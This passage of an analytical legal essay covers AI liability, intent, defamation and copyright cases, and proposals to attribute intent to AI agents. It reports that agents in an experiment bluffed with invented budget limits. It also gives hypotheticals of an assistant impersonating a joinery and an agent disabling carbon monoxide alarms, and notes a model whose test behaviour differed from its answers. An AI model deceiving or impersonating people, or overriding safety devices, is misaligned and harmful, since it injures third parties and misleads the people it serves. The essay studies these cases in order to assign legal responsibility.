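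Human intent still matters under the proposal. If a user writes a prompt to get damaging material, true or not, about a public figure, Ayres and Balkin would treat this as "actual malice". In American defamation law, that means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. A public figure has to prove actual malice, while a private person such as the joiner usually has to prove only negligence.

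They prefer to compare the developer to the maker of a badly designed product, such as a ladder that folds up under a normal load. They reject the comparison with a careless journalist because a language model predicts text and does not research a story. Courts often assess a product's design by weighing its dangers against its usefulness. In their view, a warning about invented facts would not excuse a careless design, just as a label on the ladder would not excuse a bad hinge.

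### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2025, a Georgia trial court decided a case that Ayres and Balkin had cited while it was pending. Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT wrongly told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, realised within 90 minutes that this was false. Riehl never published the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI.

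Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI before trial on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings and the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no damage, and according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction.

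Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI was at fault because a prudent man would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, the ABA Journal reports. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took, which "is not a negligence standard." Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he had none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors, and Walters called no one to dispute this.

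The judge also found that Walters was a public figure and that OpenAI's efforts ruled out actual malice. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, Walters would not have had to prove that OpenAI acted with actual malice. But he would probably still have lost, because he also failed to prove negligence.

Treating ChatGPT as a product might have given him a better argument. He could have proposed a specific safer design, such as a version that refuses to summarise lawsuits more recent than its training data, and the judge could have weighed its drawbacks against the errors it would prevent. The warnings would also have mattered less.

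A commentary from the think tank AEI welcomes the result because it rewards AI companies for disclosing their products' faults and trying to reduce them. Goldman points out that if care is measured by industry practice, OpenAI is large enough to set that practice itself. He also thinks the case was too weak to teach much about future ones. A much better test would be a lawsuit by a private person who lost a contract because of an invented conviction and who hired an expert.

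### Whose liberty?

Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give programs the protection that *Counterman* gives human speakers, because programs have no liberty. But a negligence standard would burden the people who build and use programs, who do have liberty. The easiest way for a developer to avoid negligence claims by politicians might be to make its model refuse questions about their misconduct. A voter who asked about a senator's real bribery conviction would then get no answer.

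Ayres and Balkin anticipate an objection based on listeners' rights. They reply that First Amendment protection is generally the same whether a court considers the speaker or the audience, and that we don't excuse malicious defamation because somebody wanted to hear it. But if the audience's interest deserves the same protection as the speaker's, that could be a reason to keep the actual malice rule for AI-generated statements about public figures.

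A more practical reply is that companies can cope with a duty of care if they know what it requires. Ayres and Balkin suggest a safe harbour for copyright. It would protect a company from liability if it takes a series of reasonable steps, such as filtering out long copied passages, even if some copies get through. A similar list for defamation could include checking criminal allegations against a source before displaying them. A developer that did this would have less reason to block the subject altogether.

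The liberty objection is harder to answer for individual users. Ayres and Balkin would have people take reasonable steps to verify what an AI program tells them and not spread claims that they "reasonably should know" are false. Suppose a retired teacher's blog post wrongly accuses her senator of taking bribes. The senator would have to prove actual malice if she misremembered a newspaper article, but might have to prove only carelessness if she trusted a chatbot, even though she was exercising the same freedom. A court could avoid this result by keeping the actual malice rule for her and asking whether she knew that chatbots often invent crimes. If she did and published anyway, she may well have been reckless.

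### What can a developer foresee?

Liability for negligence normally covers only foreseeable harm. Whether a harm from a general-purpose model is foreseeable usually depends on how precisely the harm is described. The purchasing assistant's developer can foresee that its model will sometimes invent a conviction, but not that it will invent a 2011 fraud conviction for this joiner.

Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, so foreseeability would exclude very few claims, and most of the argument would be about which precautions were reasonable. In *Walters*, for example, OpenAI plainly foresaw false statements, and the dispute was about what more it should have done.

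*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a debated formula under which conduct is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss, and B is the benefit of taking the risk. The expected loss should be compared with the cost of a particular precaution rather than the value of the whole product. Otherwise, developers may argue that AI is so useful that B outweighs even large risks.

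Suppose the assistant runs a million searches on named people each month, and one in 100,000 produces a false accusation that costs the victim $20,000. The expected loss is ten victims times $20,000, or $200,000 a month. A filter that checks accusations against court records would prevent 80% of this loss, or $160,000, and cost $50,000 to run. On these invented figures, leaving out the filter is careless. The deployer can't defend itself by showing that the assistant earns $5 million a month, because it could earn nearly all of that with the filter.

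The calculation needs an estimate of P, which is hard to make for harm nobody has seen before. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) sensibly concludes that developers have to test unpredictable systems extensively before release. Unpredictability is then a reason for more care and doesn't excuse developers, although testing can't reveal everything.

Users also cause harm by jailbreaking a model, which means getting round its safeguards. A developer might then argue that the user, not the developer, caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only when the attack was sophisticated, since otherwise a developer could benefit from weak safeguards.

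The standard of care might also differ between products. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests, by analogy with the law on human agents, that an agent built for one field should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent working in it. This sounds reasonable, but it could discourage the best-resourced developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to less capable companies. The hotel's suppliers would also have a reason to prefer that the hotel paste cover letters into a general chatbot rather than use a specialised agent.

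### Carelessness and criminal punishment

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that recklessness is often the minimum mental state for a crime, while civil law deals with most negligent harm. Ayres and Balkin list criminal law among the fields that depend on intention, but their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly civil.

Taken literally, their rule would be harsh in criminal law. If reasonable care replaced "knowingly and willfully" in the law on health care fraud, a hospital's finance director could go to prison for failing to audit the billing agent, even if she didn't know of any false bills. The conviction would wrongly label her carelessness as fraud.

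Presuming intent would be worse. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a murder case, the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because that instruction could relieve the prosecution of proving the accused's state of mind. A legislature might try to avoid this problem by applying the presumption to the program rather than the director, but much the same objection would apply if the presumption sent her to prison.

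Legislators could create a separate offence of negligently deploying an AI agent, with its own name and a lower penalty. They could require a gross departure from reasonable care, as the Model Penal Code does, or punish only companies. Civil penalties would avoid most of the problem. Ayres and Balkin cite a bill that US senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, which did not become law. It would have made people responsible for certain breaches of securities law involving AI, without proof of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Under it, the trading firm whose agent learned from an outdated law book could have faced a penalty for not checking what the agent had learned.

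### The Supreme Court's turn towards intent

The US Supreme Court has since moved in the opposite direction in copyright law. *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, concerned contributory infringement, in which a company is liable for helping someone else infringe. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that lower courts had, for more than 50 years, held companies liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

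In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices alleging that subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent in two ways. It can show that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did when it marketed its software to former users of Napster. Or it can show that the service is "tailored" to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. In 1984 the Court found that Sony's video recorder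 did have such a use, because people also used it to watch programmes later.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wanted to leave room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She quoted the same passage on substantial certainty that Ayres and Balkin rely on, so in her view a provider could sometimes intend what it knew would happen. But she agreed that Cox was not liable, because a notice identified only a household's connection, not the person who had used it.

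In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) say the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", but they defend the outcome. Power companies and shops that sell network cables also supply pirates, and nobody expects them to investigate their customers.

Many AI companies can use the same defence. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) concludes that a developer should not be contributorily liable just for knowing that some users infringe, if its tool has substantial lawful uses and it doesn't steer users towards infringement.

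Suppose people use an image generator to make posters of a film studio's cartoon characters, then sell the posters. The provider's liability depends on which rule applies.

| What the provider does | Under a duty of reasonable care | Contributory liability after *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that some users do this and runs good filters | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Knows the same and runs no filters | Probably liable | Not liable on that basis alone |
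| Ignores 100 notices about particular pictures | Very probably liable | Disputed |
| Advertises that it can copy the studio's characters | Liable | Liable |

*Cox* conflicts most clearly with Ayres and Balkin in the second row. The power company is also a poor comparison for this provider. Ochoa criticises the court for ignoring the difference between selling a product once and providing a service to a known customer. That difference is even larger for AI, because Cox only carried its subscribers' data, whereas an image generator receives every request and makes every picture.

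The third row is disputed because, six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California let a photographer's claims against Twitter proceed. He said the company had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the court distinguished Cox because that company had at least tried to discourage infringement. The ruling is hard to reconcile with Justice Thomas's statement that inaction is not enough, but it gives AI companies a reason to respond to infringement notices.

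In May 2026, another Californian court allowed a contributory infringement claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA. Authors alleged that NVIDIA had given customers scripts for downloading The Pile, a dataset that included about 196,640 books, and that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that the court considered the scripts separately from NVIDIA's wider set of AI development tools, which has many lawful uses. If other courts follow this approach, a company won't be able to defend a feature that has only an unlawful use by pointing to the lawful uses of the wider product.

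*Cox* leaves other claims open. A company that infringes copyright itself is liable whatever it intended, and the studio could argue that the image generator's provider, not the user, makes the copies. Ayres and Balkin would make reasonable filters a condition of the company's fair use defence. Their safe harbour therefore mostly concerns this direct liability, so *Cox* does not rule it out. In trademark law, a supplier can still be liable if it continues to supply someone it "has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa thinks this standard sounds like negligence and expects defendants to challenge it using *Cox*.

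Disney and other studios are suing the image company Midjourney, which has asked the court to narrow the case because of *Cox*. In August 2026 the studios replied that the ruling still allows claims over intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Justice Thomas's main reason for refusing to go further was that Congress normally says so when it wants to make one person liable for another's wrong. That is a reason for judges not to adopt a duty of care, but it doesn't apply to legislators. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) suggests that Congress could define the knowledge or intent that contributory liability requires, or make compulsory some of the rules on removing infringing material that are now voluntary. Congress could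 also require image generators to filter their output, and a studio would then have to prove only that the filter was missing or inadequate.

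## Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that AI programs have no intentions. Gervais and Nay think courts can treat some AI conduct as intentional whether or not that premise is true. In their view, courts use intent to decide who is bound by a promise, who deserves blame and who should pay.

### How courts find intent without reading minds

In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to believe he was serious. American statutes on electronic contracts also recognise deals that software makes without human review. The intent comes from the decision to use the software that way.

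Criminal courts require a guilty mind, but they usually infer it from what the defendant did. They also attribute states of mind to companies. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew, so a company can "know" something that no single employee knew. This method works better for knowledge than for purpose, because combining several employees' innocent purposes doesn't produce a guilty one.

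Gervais and Nay separate three questions that people often mix up when they discuss AI:

- **Status:** is the AI system a legal person, with rights and duties of its own? They say it should not be.
- **Attribution:** should the law treat what the system did as intentional, and who is responsible for it?
- **Governance:** which rules on liability, regulation and insurance would manage the risk and compensate victims?

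One objection is that treating an AI system's conduct as intentional in effect makes the system a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that the attribution applies to one area of law at a time. A court could treat a chatbot's conduct as intentional in a tort case without giving the chatbot the capacity to make contracts, own property or commit crimes.

### Two experiments on AI agents

In a May 2026 Stanford white paper, Gervais and Nay tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of purpose in people. They do not name the models they tested.

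In the first experiment, an agent had to build a working server program that checked users' identities. The researchers obstructed the agent with missing software, denied file permissions, conflicts over network ports and corrupted settings. They ran 50 trials and randomly varied the order and severity of these problems.

The agent never replaced its task with a different one, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command unchanged, and it sometimes switched to another programming language. It succeeded most often when it faced all four problems at once. Gervais and Nay think this was because small repairs would not work, so the agent had to start again with a new approach. In several failed trials, it had written complete code that the obstructed environment could not run.

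In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer was told to minimise cost, stay flexible and get the source code. The seller was told to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a model contract or a list of tactics. They reached agreement every time, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and invented contract terms their instructions had not mentioned. They also consistently bluffed, for example by making up budget limits.

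The bluffing matters more legally than the persistence. Customers want an agent that keeps working on its task, but the buyer's owner had not asked it to lie about the budget. When a human agent makes misrepresentations within its authority, the person or company it represents is generally responsible for them.

Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their controlled tests covered only a few traits and do not represent all AI systems or uses. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran the experiments and initially evaluated the results with little human guidance. They see this as another sign of autonomy, but it is also a good reason for someone else to repeat the work. The experiments had no human comparison group, and the white paper doesn't give the completion rates or the number of bluffs. Nothing in the first experiment pushed the agent toward a different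 goal, so the absence of "goal drift" is less impressive than it sounds.

### Five factors and a cancelled order

Suppose the furniture firm's purchasing assistant can now send emails. The clerk asks it to get oak table tops from the joinery two weeks early. The joinery's owner replies that she is busy with a café's order and turns down an offer to pay extra. The assistant then emails the café in the joinery's name to say that the café's order will be three months late. The café cancels, which leaves the owner free to make the table tops but costs her $15,000.

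Intent matters here because American tort law generally imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss by accident. Deliberately disrupting someone else's contract can be a tort, but doing it carelessly usually isn't. Gervais and Nay would consider five factors before treating the assistant's conduct as intentional.

| Factor | Why it counts | The email to the café |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chose means that no human specified | Strong, since the clerk asked only for an earlier date |
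| Goal persistence | The system adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing its goal | Strong, since it had already tried a request and a surcharge |
| Inducement of reliance | The system's design predictably makes people trust it | Moderate, since it writes convincing business emails but nobody designed it to win the café's trust |
| Opacity | If nobody can explain the system's behaviour, victims can't easily prove what a human intended | Weak, if the firm kept good logs |
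| Deployment context | Sensitive fields and vulnerable users justify a lower threshold | Weak, since furniture purchasing is not healthcare or a service for children |

Gervais and Nay do not assign weights to the factors or set a passing score. The first two factors are strong enough that a court using this test would probably treat the email as intentional in a tort case. The same court could refuse to do so in a criminal case, and Gervais and Nay consider this variation an advantage.

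Of these factors, only autonomy and persistence are evidence of purpose in the ordinary sense. A tutoring program doesn't act more purposefully because its pupils are children. Gervais and Nay could answer that the factors are reasons for attributing intent rather than proof of a mental state. But then "intentional" partly means that somebody ought to be held liable, and it might be clearer for a court to say so.

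The law on animals suggests a simpler approach. It often holds an animal's keeper strictly liable for harm caused by dangerous tendencies the keeper knew about, whatever the animal intended. A company that knew its agent impersonated people could be liable in the same way. Gervais and Nay reply that AI systems, unlike animals, have designers whose objectives a court can examine. That is a good reason to examine the designers, but it doesn't show why the court must also call the system's conduct intentional. The main practical benefit of calling it intentional is that the joiner could use existing torts that require intent, without waiting for new legislation.

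### Reckless deployment and endangerment

Gervais and Nay would not attribute criminal intent to an AI system, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. They would instead examine the decision to deploy it. A person may be reckless if they know that an agent pursues its goals in unpredictable ways and still release it into a risky field without good safeguards, even if they don't foresee the particular harm.

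They think experiments like theirs will make it harder for companies to deny that they knew of such risks. They would reserve negligence for risks that nobody has documented yet, and they argue that courts could treat a company that declines to test its system under stress as wilfully blind. That last argument is doubtful under *Global-Tech*, because failing to run a test is not clearly a deliberate action to avoid learning something. A white paper about invented budget limits also falls well short of proving that a particular manager knew the purchasing assistant might impersonate a joinery.

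Endangerment offences punish someone for creating a risk even if no harm follows. The Model Penal Code has an offence of recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury. Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent control the heating in a block of flats and knows that it has twice switched off the carbon monoxide alarms to avoid interruptions. If he leaves it running without fixing the problem, he may commit this offence even if every tenant is unharmed.

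That offence would not cover the joiner's lost money or most of the 2026 intrusions into computer systems, because they did not endanger anyone's life or health. Legislators would have to create new offences for those risks. Gervais and Nay regard criminal law as a last resort and want any new offence limited to high-risk uses, since a broad one could discourage innovation.

Prosecutors can also use an endangerment offence against the wrong person. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). Federal investigators had found that she was distracted and failed to watch the road, so she bore some blame. But the person nearest the machine is often the easiest to prosecute. A new offence should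 therefore cover managers' decisions, such as removing a safeguard or giving an agent access to a dangerous system.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The main real case Gervais and Nay rely on is that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who became attached to a chatbot on Character.AI and killed himself in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. She alleged that the company had designed the chatbot to respond with empathy and prolong conversations, and that it had failed to direct her son to help when he mentioned suicide.

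The defendants argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Mukherjee and Chang quote the court as "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The court also let the product claim proceed based on the chatbot's design, including its humanlike mannerisms and lack of age checks. In July 2025, the court refused to certify an early appeal.

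Gervais and Nay emphasise that the court considered how the chatbot behaved and what the company could foresee, and did not treat its lack of consciousness as decisive. Because the company chose features that simulate concern, they think tort law can treat those features' influence on users as intended. Some experts cited by Fortune (2026) argue that humanlike chatbots that hold long conversations and remember personal details encourage emotional bonds.

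*Garcia* gives this theory only limited support. Negligence and product liability don't require intent, so Ayres and Balkin could cite the ruling just as easily for a duty of reasonable care. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that such rulings do not strictly adopt their approach. They also describe some of Garcia's claims about the design as findings, although the court was deciding only whether her allegations were enough for the case to continue.

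In January 2026, before trial, Garcia agreed to settle the case with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the lawsuit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not include the terms, according to the Associated Press (2026). Because the case settled, the court did not rule on whether the chatbot's design caused the boy's death.

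### Giving AI agents legal duties

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), would go further and place legal duties on AI agents themselves. An agent would be a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily any rights, roughly the opposite of a young child, who has many rights and few duties. They answer the objection that an AI system is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they argue, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

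The people who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent would have to ensure that its design makes it refuse illegal actions. O'Keefe and colleagues support this requirement most strongly for government, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. They would require agents to pass a test of law-following before being deployed in sensitive government roles. Outside government, courts could award damages when an agent without such a design breaks the law and causes harm, and legislators could sometimes add penalties even if nobody is harmed.

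This approach needs some way to deal with laws that require a mental state. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several:

- **Outward facts.** A court could presume that an agent knows whatever information someone gave it for the task, and could use the instructions of its user and developer as evidence of its intent.
- **Written reasoning.** If the agent wrote that an action would have a certain result, this is evidence that it knew.
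- **Internal evidence.** Researchers may learn to detect plans and expectations in a model's internal workings.
- **All the evidence together.** A court could weigh everything that shaped the agent's behaviour, as one scholar has proposed for companies.
- **No mental element.** Legislators could write separate offences for AI agents that depend only on conduct, or on what a reasonable person would have expected.

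The assistant's written reasoning could settle the café case if it included a line such as "they will cancel if they expect a delay". But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. The mismatch between Mythos 5's conduct and its answers in the UK AI Security Institute's tests is another reason to be cautious.

Removing the mental element avoids this problem. O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a minor offence, making a false written statement to obtain property. An agent would comply if it never made a false statement while trying to obtain someone's property, whatever it believed. Taken literally, this is too strict, because an agent selling a second-hand printer would break the rule by repeating its owner's honest mistake about the printer's age. The reasonable-person version solves this, but it is close to the negligence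 standard that Ayres and Balkin propose.

Neither version works well for spoofing, where the crime is placing a bid while planning to cancel it. An agent that could never cancel a bid would be almost useless for trading, so its designers would need a way to check its plan when it places the bid. That would again require inferring intent. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of method to further research.

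### Tracing fault through a graph

Treating the email to the café as intentional doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the furniture firm and the companies that built the assistant. Gervais and Nay rely on the law of agency, which makes an employer responsible for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job. Mukherjee and Chang object that a legal agent must be a person who agrees to act for someone else. They would instead use the AI system's design to assess the people who made and used it, treating its goals as evidence of their intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of their foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of reasonable care.

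They would then draw a graph with a point for each person, company and AI system, and an arrow wherever one influenced another. They would give each arrow a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, based on how much that influence contributed to the harm and how blameworthy it was. Only the people and companies can be liable.

In the main example, a user asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material. If the developer rewarded speed above legal compliance, ignored warnings in the system's logs and installed weak filters, the developer's arrow is heavy. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent, but heavy if the user told the system to bypass a competitor's access controls.

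The table applies the same method to the café.

| Arrow | Evidence for a heavy weight | Evidence for a light weight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to assistant | Tests repeatedly showed impersonation, and the developer released the model anyway | Thorough tests found no impersonation, and the safeguards were strong |
| Deployer to assistant | The product could email strangers in any company's name without approval | The product required approval, and the furniture firm found a way round it |
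| Clerk to assistant | The clerk wrote, "Get the café out of the way, I don't care how" | The clerk asked only for an earlier date and never saw the email |

If all three arrows are light, nobody is at fault and the joiner bears the loss. Mukherjee and Chang accept this result because they want to protect careful developers from liability for unforeseeable behaviour.

A judge or jury would choose the weights after hearing the evidence, without a formula, so the graph is better for organising a dispute than for resolving it. It is most useful for making a court consider each person's contribution separately. But part of the CreatorBot example is already out of date. Mukherjee and Chang finished their article a month before *Cox*, and they treat a user's specific knowledge of infringement as a basis for contributory liability, whereas under *Cox* knowledge alone is not enough.

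If courts use the system's own warnings as proof of foresight, developers could also be encouraged to record fewer of them. Gervais and Nay would partly remedy this by letting courts draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled a system but can't reconstruct what it did.

Mukherjee and Chang admit that some new behaviours may not be traceable to any design choice. The problem is worse on platforms where thousands of agents interact, because an agent may pick up a harmful strategy from other people's agents.

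### If a prompt can change the goal

An employee usually has some purposes of their own, but the same AI model will act as a buyer or a seller depending on a few lines in its prompt. In the negotiation experiment, the two agents' opposing goals came entirely from their instructions. This could mean that the purpose belongs to whoever wrote the prompt and that the agent's behaviour adds nothing to it.

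Gervais and Nay's closest reply is that the law has never required intent to originate in the actor. A company's intent comes from its staff, and an employee who negotiates a lease is pursuing the employer's goal. It also doesn't matter that a purpose could easily have been different. A burglar still intended to steal even if a friend could have talked him out of it.

This reply is weaker on the means than on the goal, because the clerk's prompt explains why the assistant tried to get the table tops early but not why it impersonated the joinery. The impersonation came from the model's training, the deployer's settings, the clerk's wording or some combination.

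Investigators could find out which by rerunning the task with different prompts. Suppose the assistant impersonates someone in 30 of 100 runs with the clerk's exact words, but in none when they add "do not deceive anyone". The deployer could have prevented the harm with one sentence, which is good evidence of carelessness if it knew or should have known of the danger. If the assistant still impersonates people in 25 runs with the added instruction, the problem lies deeper in the model, and the developer has more to explain. Either result is better evidence of what precautions people could have taken than of whether the assistant had a purpose of its own.

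### Whether the agent becomes a scapegoat

Critics worry that a company will say "the AI intended it" to avoid responsibility. Gervais and Nay answer that under their approach the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target". If a court treats the assistant's trick as intentional, the furniture firm becomes liable for an intentional tort. Under the present approach, the clerk, the firm and the developer can each blame the system's autonomy. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI partly because it would shift blame away from people who still have meaningful control.

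O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the real danger is an agent without duties, because people could use it to do things that a human employee would have to refuse. They would also place duties on developers and users, so the agent's duty would not replace theirs. The Mukherjee and Chang graph deals with the worry most directly, because it includes the AI system in the chain but assigns it no liability.

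These answers are convincing for civil claims, where an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without being at fault itself. They are less convincing in criminal law, because Gervais and Nay would neither punish the assistant nor transfer its intent to the clerk. If the offence requires intent and neither the clerk nor the managers were even reckless, the gap remains.

Attribution can also protect the wrong company. If the furniture firm is the employer in this comparison, the joiner will naturally sue it, although the developer may have known far more about the assistant's behavior and been much better able to pay. Gervais and Nay say responsibility should be divided according to what each party controlled, but their five factors don't show how. For systems too opaque for anyone to prove fault, they suggest compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund, which could pay the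 joiner her $15,000 without a trial about what the assistant intended.
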